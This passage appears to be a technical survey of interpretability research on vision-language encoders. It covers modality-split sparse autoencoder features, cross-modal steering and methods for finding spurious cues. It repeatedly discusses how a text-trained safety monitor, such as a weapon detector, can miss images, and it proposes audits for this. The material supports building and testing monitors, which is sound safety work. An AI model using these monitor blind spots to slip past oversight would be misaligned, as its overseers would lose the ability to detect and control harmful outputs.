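Text is easier to collect and label than images, so a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse help with weapons may build its safety monitor entirely from text. The monitor could be a linear probe or a dictionary feature that fires when someone writes about a gun. If a user uploads a photograph of a gun, the monitor will catch it only if the model represents the photograph and the word with the same internal concept. The CLIP neurons that responded to both a spider and the written word "spider" don't show whether image features match the features for typed text, because the word was part of a picture and went through the image encoder.

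### The modality gap

CLIP-style encoders learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors, yet image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors of two images, or of two texts, are typically more similar than those of an image and a text.

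An invented example with four-entry vectors shows how matching can still work:

| Input | "Image" entry | "Text" entry | "Dog" entry | "Cat" entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Caption "dog" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Caption "cat" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The dog photo is closer to the cat photo (dot product 0.64) than to its own caption, "dog" (0.36), and its dot product with the caption "cat" is 0. Zero-shot classification still gives the right answer because it compares the photo only with captions.

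Suppose a monitor in this space raises an alarm when a vector's dot product with the caption "dog" exceeds 0.8. It catches that caption (1.0) and ignores the caption "cat" (0.64), but it misses the dog photo (0.36). A monitor that instead uses the "dog" caption minus the "cat" caption, (0, 0, 0.6, −0.6), separates dogs from cats in both text and images. Both dog inputs score 0.36 and both cat inputs score −0.36. This depends on "dog" having the same direction in images and text, which isn't guaranteed in a real encoder.

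### Dictionaries that split by modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 vectors from COCO images and captions. For each feature they computed a modality score,

score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on texts)

A score of 1 means the feature fires only on images, and 0 means only on texts. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. The researchers describe almost all features as single-modality, but they show this only in histograms, without a percentage. Some features scored around 0.5, though these accounted for very little of the total activation.

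The split seems to persist across training runs. In SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the activation. These features were almost the same in runs with different random starts, with a stability of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for the whole dictionary. The strongest features also stayed much the same whether the training data had five images per text or five texts per image.

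Many of the features that fire on only one modality nevertheless have directions that barely distinguish images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's sparsity rule. Suppose a "dog" direction has a reading of 0.30 on dog photos and 0.22 on dog captions, and the SAE sets readings below 0.25 to zero. The feature then fires only on photos, although its direction carries information about dogs in both. An auditor who finds a feature that doesn't fire on text should therefore check its readings before the cutoff is applied.

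To find image features and text features that work together, the researchers defined a bridge score for features i and j over matched images and captions:

Bᵢⱼ = mean(zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on the caption) × (dᵢ·dⱼ)

The score is high when the two features activate on the same image-text pairs and have similar directions. In CLIP, for example, it links a text feature for bananas to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces.

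The sum of all the bridge scores is the average dot product between the rebuilt image vectors and the rebuilt vectors of their captions, so each score is one feature pair's contribution to that similarity. However, an encoder has to give the right caption a higher similarity than the wrong ones, and two features that are active on nearly everything could have a high bridge score but raise the similarity to every caption equally. The score is good for picking pairs to test further, but it doesn't show that the encoder needs them to match images with text.

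### Training a dictionary to share its features

If the SAE causes part of the split, a different training objective might reduce it. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, add a penalty on the codes z and w of a matched image and caption:

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If each code has one active feature with a strength of 1, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41) when both use the same feature and 2 when they use different ones. The researchers also prove that any split dictionary can be turned into one where every matched pair shares a feature. But the theorem allows one extra dictionary entry per pair, so a million pairs could require a million extra entries. Such a dictionary would exist mathematically, but its entries might not represent anything a person would call a concept.

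Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, assumed that a shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in text. They added a training term, with a small weight of about 0.0001, that rewards similar codes for a matched image and caption. This also pushes each concept towards equal use in images and text. They trained matching-pursuit SAEs with and without the term on a million vectors from each of six encoders.

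The alignment ratio in this table compares how much shared features contribute to the similarity between matched pairs with how much single-modality features do. The last column shows how much retrieval performance fell after the researchers deleted the single-modality features. Each cell gives the value for the ordinary SAE first, then the value for the aligned one.

| Encoder | Variance explained | Alignment ratio | Retrieval loss |
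|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.9% → 83.7% | 0.33 → 4.23 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.3% → 78.7% | 1.57 → 4.09 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 75.4% → 74.2% | 4.07 → 16.02 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, Large | 75.5% → 74.7% | 8.74 → 16.58 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 78.8% → 78.4% | 1.37 → 2.18 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 88.4% → 88.5% | 0.71 → 1.48 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

The ratio rises more than tenfold in the smallest CLIP and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other models. Dhimoïla and colleagues write that it rises more than tenfold across models, which is true only of the smallest CLIP.

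The retrieval column is stronger evidence than the ratio because it comes from an intervention. Except in CLIP ViT-B/32, deleting the single-modality features barely reduced retrieval performance, even with the ordinary SAE. This helps explain the result from Papadimitriou and colleagues. A few very active features mostly mark a vector as an image or a text, and they take up much of the activation without helping to match anything. Deleting them also merged the image and text regions, which shifting the two averages together did not do.

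The training term encourages shared features, so finding some is weak evidence by itself. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore tested the term on artificial data with known directions. When the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, the aligned SAE matched the true pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary SAE. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82. The term didn't produce false shared features in this test, but the artificial vectors were exact sparse sums of directions, and real vectors may not be.

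### One concept with two directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object that both penalties treat an image feature and a text feature as a single direction, when the two may have different directions. They trained separate SAEs on image vectors and text vectors from four encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, then looked for image and text features whose activations rise and fall together across matched images and captions.

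An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58. For the policemen features, the cosine was 0.50. Even when two features had a correlation above 0.8, they usually pointed in somewhat different directions.

Some of the difference may come from SAE training. When Fel and colleagues trained TopK SAEs twice on the same DINOv2 activations, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54. A fair baseline would compare two image SAEs trained from different random starts, using only features that fire together.

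If the image and word directions really do differ, a single shared direction can't fully capture both. When their cosine is ρ, the direction halfway between them misses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length of each, which is 21% for baseball. Lee and colleagues prove, for a simplified SAE with a single concept, that either penalty produces this halfway direction if its weight is high enough.

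Their alternative is to keep the two SAEs separate and renumber the text features afterwards, so that each has the same number as the image feature it correlates with best overall. They tested the codes on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and measured retrieval by how often the top result was correct.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Caption from image | Image from caption | ImageNet zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
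| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| With the term from Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| With the penalty from Kaushik and colleagues | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The matched features also worked for steering. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues picked the text feature most associated with the object and added the direction of the matching image feature to the vectors of 100 images without that object. The real images nearest to the resulting vectors contained the object more often than they did with the other methods.

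The correspondences in the last row come from the data, since nothing in the SAE training rewarded them. But the algorithm has to match every live text feature, however weak the correlation, so an auditor should discard the weak matches. All these codes also lose a great deal compared with the full vectors, with which the ViT-B/32 encoder that Qin and colleagues used scored 68.8% on ImageNet.

The training term helped in Dhimoïla and colleagues' own tests, which seems to contradict the table, but the two teams measured different things. Lee and colleagues compared codes, in which two baseball features with different numbers have nothing in common. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared rebuilt vectors, in which the same two features still add to the similarity because their directions have a cosine of 0.58. The code comparison is more relevant to a monitor that watches one numbered feature, because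 such a monitor could miss images even when the encoder matches them to the right words.

### Features that fire for both inside a chatbot

A chatbot processes image tokens and text with the same language model, so the two have more opportunity to share features. In 2024, Anthropic reported that features from a dictionary trained only on Claude 3 Sonnet's text activations also fired on images. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to photographs of it. Later work on open models has found that whether features respond to both text and images depends on the layer and the model.

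*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) connected a frozen vision encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with a trained projector, then applied SAEs trained on Gemma's activations on text. The SAEs described image tokens well only from about layer 18 of 26. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same delay in two sizes of Gemma, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the text SAEs didn't fit the image tokens at any layer. The features of a text-trained monitor would therefore not describe image tokens well at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B or at any layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both studies kept the language model frozen, so a chatbot whose language model has also trained on images may behave differently.

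A feature that fires for both images and text may not mean the same thing in each. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that for most ImageNet classes, images and text about the class shared some of their most active features in LLaVA 1.5, but calls this evidence preliminary. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, checked meanings directly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal chatbot. For each feature, they used language models to summarise the image regions and the text that activated it most, and to judge whether the two summaries agreed.

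Liao and colleagues also trained a structured SAE. It groups image patches into regions by attention and position, encourages patches in the same region to share features, and discourages a feature from firing in several regions. These rules apply only to images, so the training doesn't directly encourage a feature to have the same meaning in text. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it. Each cell gives the value for the ordinary SAE, then the structured one.

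| Layer | Features that fire for both | Of these, same meaning | Fire for both with the same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

About two thirds of the features that fired for both images and text meant different things in each. One responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Liao and colleagues present the higher agreement rate as a gain from the structured SAE, but that SAE also had far fewer features that fired for both. At three of the four layers, a smaller share of its features had the same meaning in images and text. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automatic judge can miss an agreement or report a false one. An auditor should still read a feature's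 top images and top texts separately before giving it a single name.

### Changing one side and measuring the other

A feature that means the same thing in text and images might still have no effect on the model's answers about images. Researchers test this by applying a direction learned from text to image tokens and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Kravets and colleagues did this by removing and replacing objects. To remove a cat, they subtracted the text SAE's "cat" direction from the patches that showed it, and to replace it, they added the direction for another object. They compared an ordinary projector with one also trained so that text SAEs could reconstruct its image tokens. A language model scored the answers for 100 COCO images. An answer got 2 if the edit worked, 1 if it worked but the answer mentioned new things that weren't in the image, and 0 if it failed.

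| Vision encoder and projector | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, fitted to text SAEs | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| CLIP, ordinary | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, fitted to text SAEs | 0.40 | 0.18 |

With the ordinary projector and DINOv2, replacement failed on 97 of the 100 images. The text directions barely affected what the model recognized in the images until training made the image tokens fit them. Training therefore imposed the shared features in the second row, and an auditor can learn little from them about a chatbot that somebody else trained. They are useful to a developer who can choose the projector and wants text features to work on images.

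Even the fitted projector didn't help with CLIP, probably because CLIP's features are often most active away from the objects they name. When a feature named an object in the picture, its most active patch lay on that object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but 20% with CLIP, so editing the cat's patches may miss where CLIP stores the cat. The removal scores also need careful interpretation, because an edit counts as successful if the word disappears from the answer, even if the edit introduces other details. After one edit removed a cat, the chatbot described a person with a red scarf on the couch. About half of the removals with DINOv2 introduced details of this kind.

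*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu et al., 2025) reports better transfer without any such training. The researchers took directions from the text-only language models inside several multimodal chatbots and used them to steer answers about images. Accuracy rose by up to 7.3% on spatial relationships and up to 3.3% on counting.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of transfer in both directions, in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They used three open models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For each concept, they made 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", averaged the difference between the activations, and added the result to the tokens of an image as the model generated it. They also learned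 directions from pairs of edited images and applied them to text. They used a language model to judge whether the output had shifted, and its judgments agreed moderately well with people's.

Recovery is the effect of the transferred direction divided by the effect of one learned in the same modality, so 1 means that it works equally well. These are averages over models and layers:

| Concept | Text direction applied to images | Image direction applied to text |
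|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Nobody had trained these models to pass a transfer test, so the shared directions are not a product of training for it. The values above 1 are less impressive than they look, because in two of the models the text directions are compared with image directions that steered images poorly. Directions for left and right hardly transferred at all. This need not conflict with the gains on spatial relationships that Gan and colleagues report, because these directions mostly failed even within one modality here, and making a model answer more accurately is a different task from making it draw something on the left.

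The transfer worked despite a large modality gap. In one model's middle layers, Zeng and colleagues found that happy images were, on average, over ten times as far from happy sentences as from sad images, yet the happy-minus-sad directions from images and from text had a cosine of 0.47. As in the dog and cat example, the difference between two concepts carried over even though images and text sat in different places. The cosine only weakly predicted whether a direction would transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.38 across concepts, layers and models, so an auditor can't measure angles instead of running the intervention.

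Directions can also carry unintended associations. A direction from English to French sentences added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters to images and made the people look more feminine. A safety direction trained on text might likewise pick out images by style as well as content.

Sharing features can also lose information. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a shared sparse code between a frozen DINOv2 and a frozen language model. With the shared code, 9.1% of captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 12.2% without it. But a test for spatial relations scored 76.1% on the original visual features and 65.5% after they were adapted to language. A robot monitor that has to detect whether a hand is next to the gripper would do better to read the original visual features.

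Zeng and colleagues suggest that an intervention that makes a model safer in text should carry over to images, but neither they nor the other teams tested a safety intervention. An auditor can test a text-trained weapon monitor on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether a weapon is present. With the threshold set on text, the share of weapon photographs that trigger the alarm shows how much protection carries over, and the share of weapon-free photographs that trigger it is the false alarm rate. If detection is poor, the auditor can try later layers, or a direction built from the difference between examples with and without weapons rather than from weapon examples alone. The auditor can then subtract the monitor's direction from the image tokens to see whether the chatbot uses it. If the chatbot still describes the gun, it has another way of representing guns that the monitor doesn't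 cover.

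## Finding the spurious cues an encoder relies on

A model can recognise an object by something that tends to appear with it. Photographs of freight cars in ImageNet often show graffiti, so an encoder trained on them can learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. Graffiti is a spurious feature here, meaning a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection with it. Written words and an object's position in a robot's training scenes can also be spurious features.

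An auditor has three questions to answer about a cue:

- Does the encoder represent it? A linear probe can test this by predicting from the encoder's vectors whether an image contains graffiti.
- Does the model use it? To find out, the auditor removes or adds the cue and checks whether the output changes.
- Does using it cause errors once the correlation breaks? This test needs freight cars without graffiti, and graffiti without freight cars.

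Answering yes to the first question does not indicate a fault, since a good encoder should represent graffiti. Even a yes to the second may be harmless where the correlation holds. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.2, an open multimodal chatbot, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Tests using only street photographs would have missed this drop.

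### Comparing images with and without a cue

SpurLens searches for such cues automatically:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures of a given object. Further prompts filter out parts of the object and anything a detector would struggle to find.
2. An object detector, OWLv2, looks for each cue in every image. An image's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence.
3. For each cue, the program takes the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
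4. It asks the chatbot, in three different wordings, whether the object is in the picture.

When every image contains the object, the result is a gap in recognition:

gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

The same subtraction on images without the object shows how much the cue increases hallucination. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap.

In all five chatbots tested, that cue was a wrist rest for keyboards in COCO. Qwen2-VL recognised keyboards 42.2 percentage points more often in the images that scored highest for wrist rests, and GPT-4o-mini 67.2 points more often. However, wrist rests probably appear mostly in close photographs of desks, where the keyboard is large and easy to see, which may explain part of the gap.

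The table gives averages over the COCO categories. Hallucination is the share of yes answers when the object is absent.

| Chatbot | Recognition with / without cue | Gap | Gap from random rankings | Hallucination with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% / 80.1% | 15.2 | 8.7 | 13.5% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% / 86.4% | 10.5 | – | 6.8% / 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% / 80.0% | 14.8 | 8.6 | 18.1% / 3.8% |
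| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% / 79.6% | 16.0 | 8.4 | 21.8% / 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.2% / 1.4% |

The random rankings are needed because the largest of many gaps will be large even if no cue has any effect. Hosseini and colleagues ranked the images at random 16 times and kept the largest gap, which was about half the gap SpurLens found. On HardImageNet, a collection of 15 categories with strong spurious cues, the two gaps were almost equal for Qwen2-VL (5.9 points against 5.3), so chance could explain nearly all of what the search found there.

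The detector seems reliable enough. People agreed with it on about 93% of the COCO images they checked, and when they labelled the cues for 20 object-cue pairs by hand, the gaps computed from their labels correlated at 0.988 with those computed from the detector's.

Warning Qwen2-VL about a spurious cue did not help much. On HardImageNet, its recognition without a warning was 98.1% when the cue was present and 91.9% when it was absent. With a prompt that named the strongest cue and included a warning that it proved nothing about the object, recognition was 97.0% and 88.9%, so the gap grew from 6.2 to 8.1 percentage points.

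SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 proposes and a detector can locate. Its filters discard "sunlight", for instance, and it cannot test camera angle or image compression. It also needs enough images with the cue and enough without it, so an auditor of a warehouse robot could not use it to test a cue that appears in every picture of the warehouse.

### Removing patches

For a more direct test, Hosseini and colleagues deleted only the patches that showed the object before they entered the vision encoder, then asked whether the object was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL answered yes for 35.3% of the images with the strongest cue and 15.1% of those without it, compared with 40.0% and 16.4% for LLaVA. Since the object is no longer visible in either group, its size can't directly explain the difference. But the surroundings may still contain real evidence of the object, such as a shadow, and the encoders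 weren't trained on images with missing patches. Qwen2-VL also answered yes for 5.5% of completely black images.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one patch token at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls:

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

ŷ is the confidence with all 196 patches, and ŷ₋ₖ is the confidence without patch k. Deleting a patch's token avoids covering the patch with a black or grey square, which can itself change the prediction. The method then compares the drops in confidence from patches outside a box around the object with the drops from patches inside it. One index is the ratio of the average drop outside to the average drop inside, and the other is the same ratio for the largest drops. A value above 1 means that the patches outside the box matter more.

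The average and maximum indices can give different results. Suppose a hummingbird's box contains 20 patches, and removing one lowers the confidence by 0.02 on average and 0.06 at most. For the 176 patches outside the box, the average drop is 0.001, but removing one patch of a bird feeder lowers the confidence by 0.12. The average index is 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, which looks safe, but the maximum index is 0.12/0.06 = 2, which points to the feeder.

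This method shows where in the image the evidence is without needing a list of possible cues. However, it doesn't name the cue, and it needs a bounding box for every object. If a cue covers many patches, such as a snowfield behind a dog sled, removing one patch has little effect because the others still show snow. The method also counts a watermark across the object as legitimate evidence because the watermark is inside the box.

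### How much of the bias is in the encoder

A chatbot's error could come from its language model, which was trained on many sentences about keyboards on desks. To test the encoder alone, Hosseini and colleagues averaged the token vectors from Qwen2-VL's vision encoder for each HardImageNet picture and trained a linear classifier on the averages for each of the 15 categories. They left the 100 pictures with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest in each category out of training, then compared each classifier's accuracy on those two groups.

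The gap averaged roughly 6 points, about the same as for the whole chatbot, and shrank with more training data. Hosseini and colleagues conclude in one place that the encoder is largely responsible for the bias, and in another that it is partially responsible. The second claim is easier to defend, because the classifiers and the chatbot often struggled with different objects. Across categories, their gaps had a correlation of only 0.25 (0.48 by rank).

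The classifiers may also have added some bias. They learned from pictures in which the cues usually accompany the objects, so any classifier could learn to treat snow as evidence of a dog sled if the encoder represents snow at all. The experiment shows that the encoder's vectors make the cue easy to use. To measure how much of the chatbot's own error comes from the cue, researchers would have to remove it from the vectors and run the rest of the chatbot on the edited vectors.

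### Searching without a classification task

Some systems never assign a label. An image search ranks pictures by their similarity to a query, and for a query such as "good person" no ranking is correct. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for cues in such rankings. One model captions every image, a second extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering step merges synonyms. The encoder under test then ranks the images for a query, and the program compares how often each description e occurs near the top and overall:

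Δ(e) = share of the top k images with e − share of all images with e

It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples and keeps the descriptions whose 95% interval excludes zero.

The researchers turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched the set for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 results was grey, which would happen about once in a million times (0.5²⁰) if colour had played no role. On a set of faces, the encoder AIMv2 ranked smiling people higher for the query "good". For the query "person", descriptions of Asian women were 18.7 points more common among its top results than in the whole set, and descriptions of Asian men were 16.9 points more common.

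Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" query on a second set of faces to check that such results come from the encoder rather than from one set of photographs. Of 15 associations, 14 had the same direction, but some were much weaker. The "shirt" association fell from 6.1 points to 0.4 with one version of CLIP.

The captioning model makes mistakes and has biases of its own. Parent and colleagues prove that these shrink the measured difference without reversing it, as long as the model mentions e more often when e is present than when it is absent:

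expected Δ_measured = (α − β) · Δ_true

where α is the rate of correct mentions and β the rate of false ones. If a captioner mentions 60% of real smiles and invents a smile on 10% of other faces, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10. The proof assumes the same error rates at the top of the ranking as elsewhere. That may fail if, say, the encoder favours bright portraits and the captioner notices more smiles in them. The guarantee is also weak for small samples. For the top 100 of 2,000 images, it gives 95% confidence in the direction only when the expected measured difference exceeds about 15 points, while the published lists include differences of 5.

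SPELUNKA shows which images an encoder prefers for a query, but people still have to decide whether a preference is harmful. It misses anything the captions leave out.

### Reading cues from the weights

The searches so far begin with images and see how the model responds. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, begin inside the model with a cross-layer transcoder, the sparse stand-in for an encoder's MLPs. The strength of the connection from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

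w(s→t) = (sum of what s writes into the layers between s and t) · (direction that t reads)

This number depends only on the transcoder's weights, so two features can have a large w without ever being active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply w by the share of images in which both features are active. The resulting network of features is called a concept circuit.

They checked the connections by replacing the ten most strongly connected features for a class with their average values. Accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes changed as follows:

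| Encoder | Original | Ten random features | Ten by w alone | Ten by weighted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 66% | 60% | 44% |

The strongly connected features clearly matter. Differences of a few points mean little, since removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by six.

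To find spurious cues, Chen and colleagues pick the feature with the most influence on a class and collect pictures of that class from three datasets. They then look for features that are strongly connected to that feature but rarely active in those pictures. In the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, this search found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had found by other means. These two cases are evidence that the model uses such cues, but they don't show how often it goes wrong, because the paper gives no accuracy figures for freight cars without graffiti.

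The rule has a serious gap because it counts a feature as genuine evidence if the feature is strongly connected to the class and often active in pictures of it. A cue that appears with the object in nearly every photograph, such as water behind a ship, would pass as genuine, although its absence could cause the most errors. A rare but legitimate view of the object could look spurious. A person also has to look at the images that activate a feature most to learn that it means "graffiti".

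### Traces of the camera and the file

Looking at the images that most activate a feature can't help when the cue is invisible. JPEG compression, resizing, sharpening and camera settings all leave faint patterns in a photograph's pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, shows that encoders detect these traces and explains where this sensitivity comes from. The top images for a compression feature might show only unrelated objects.

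They use measures that separate the three questions:

- Metadata prediction tests whether the encoder represents the traces. A linear classifier receives the encoder's vectors and predicts, for example, which of six compression levels an image has, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.
- Semantic prediction tests recognition. The label of an image comes from the labels of the images with the most similar vectors.
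- Distraction tests whether the traces interfere with recognition. In one run, images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image, and all others have a different one. The second run reverses this. The content is the same in both, so an encoder that ignored compression would score the same, and the distraction is the difference between the two accuracies.

In the camera version of the distraction test, the encoder is given a query photograph and must find another of the same subject taken with a different type of camera. The wrong candidates come either from the same type of camera as the query or from the other type.

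**The correlation in ordinary data.** Stojnić and colleagues suspected that encoders learn the traces because they help predict the label. They measured the association between class and compression settings with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other:

V = √( χ² / (n · (m − 1)) )

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence, n is the number of images, and m is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a much larger version with about 21,000 classes. In four families of networks, the models trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more of the traces and were more affected by them.

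This comparison is weak by itself because the training recipes differed slightly and chance accounts for part of both V values. With 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, random settings would give a V of about √(999/1,280,000) = 0.028, and the level for ImageNet-21k would be near 0.04.

The better evidence comes from training sets in which the researchers controlled the correlation between JPEG compression and class. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed each image using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, then trained a ResNet-50 on the result.

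With p at zero, the network could barely predict the compression level, and did worse than a network trained on the original ImageNet. As p rose, it encoded more of the traces, and they interfered more with its predictions. Accuracy on ordinary test images held up at first and then fell, while accuracy on test images with the same artificial pairing of class and compression rose, because the network had learned a rule that depended on that pairing.

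Networks trained with a compression cue also became better at predicting resizing, camera make and aperture, although nobody had paired those with the classes. They appear to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general. Early layers contained plenty of this information in all the networks. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet discarded some of it in the deeper layers, while one trained with a strong correlation between compression and class accumulated more. A probe on an early layer would therefore have flagged both networks, which is a good reason to test distraction as well.

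**Controlling the camera settings.** Stojnić and colleagues repeated the experiment with captioned images from LAION, about 40 million of which still have camera data. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that photographs of football were taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166.

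Encoders trained with CLIP's loss on the first set were the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognition. Those trained on the third set were the best at recognition and tended to be the least affected by the type of camera. This held for three architectures. How well the encoders could predict the camera settings followed a less clear pattern, so the effect depends more on how they use the traces than on whether a probe can find them.

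Self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to the traces that cameras and compression leave in images than encoders trained on labels or captions, because their training has no labels or captions that the traces could help predict. They can still learn to use the traces, since two crops of one photograph share the same compression, which helps the encoder match them. For a robot, the risk is a change that affects every image at once. If a warehouse replaces its cameras or compresses its video more heavily, the encoder could become less accurate even though the pictures look the same to the staff.

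### Why augmentation and a linear correction help

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images. They added the colour changes, blur and conversion to grey that DINOv2 uses. Blur removes much of the fine detail in which compression leaves its patterns, and random colour changes disturb the camera's colour signature. These traces then no longer predict the label reliably, but a dog's shape still does, so training favours the shape.

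The second remedy works on an encoder that is already trained. It adds one linear layer, f, after the encoder and trains it against a linear classifier, h, in ten alternating rounds. In each round, h learns to predict an image's compression from f(x), and then f learns to make h's predictions uniform. Two more loss terms keep f(x) close to the encoder's original vector x and push apart the vectors of images that have the same compression.

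A linear layer can do this because a linear classifier could read the traces, which means they lie along directions the layer can shrink. The training images also make it easier to preserve the content. The researchers themselves recompressed ImageNet pictures, so compression gives f no information about what a picture shows.

These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet:

| Measure | Original | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
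|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting compression (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Predicting resizing (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Distraction by compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Recognition | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The linear layer trained only on compression also reduced the influence of resizing and camera type, which matches how reliance on these cues had spread. Stojnić and colleagues describe the remedies as preserving performance, but recognition fell by 1.7 points with both. The augmented network did better on unusual images, though, rising from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The linear layer often helped CLIP-style encoders on such images and sometimes hurt DINOv2, where there was less to correct.

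Compression can still be predicted from the remaining traces with better-than-chance accuracy, and a later nonlinear component might recover more information about it.

### Removing a visible cue

When the auditor knows the cue's direction d, scaled to length one, the simplest repair subtracts it from the vector:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

Parent and colleagues removed the direction for "black-and-white" from the query "expensive". Afterwards, grey pictures appeared near the top of the results about as often as in the whole set. Removing a cue's direction also removes any part of the user's intended concept that lies along it. If the cosine between the cue and the concept is 0.3, the concept loses 9% of its squared length, and at 0.6 it loses 36%.

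Cues with no single direction need a broader repair. Chen and colleagues tried one on Waterbirds, a test that places waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. They listed the features CLIP used on pictures with water and those it used on pictures with land. Features on both lists presumably describe birds and the rest describe backgrounds, so the researchers replaced each of the others with its average value.

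| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE, removing land words chosen by hand | 97% | 60% |
| SAE features | 99% | 53% |
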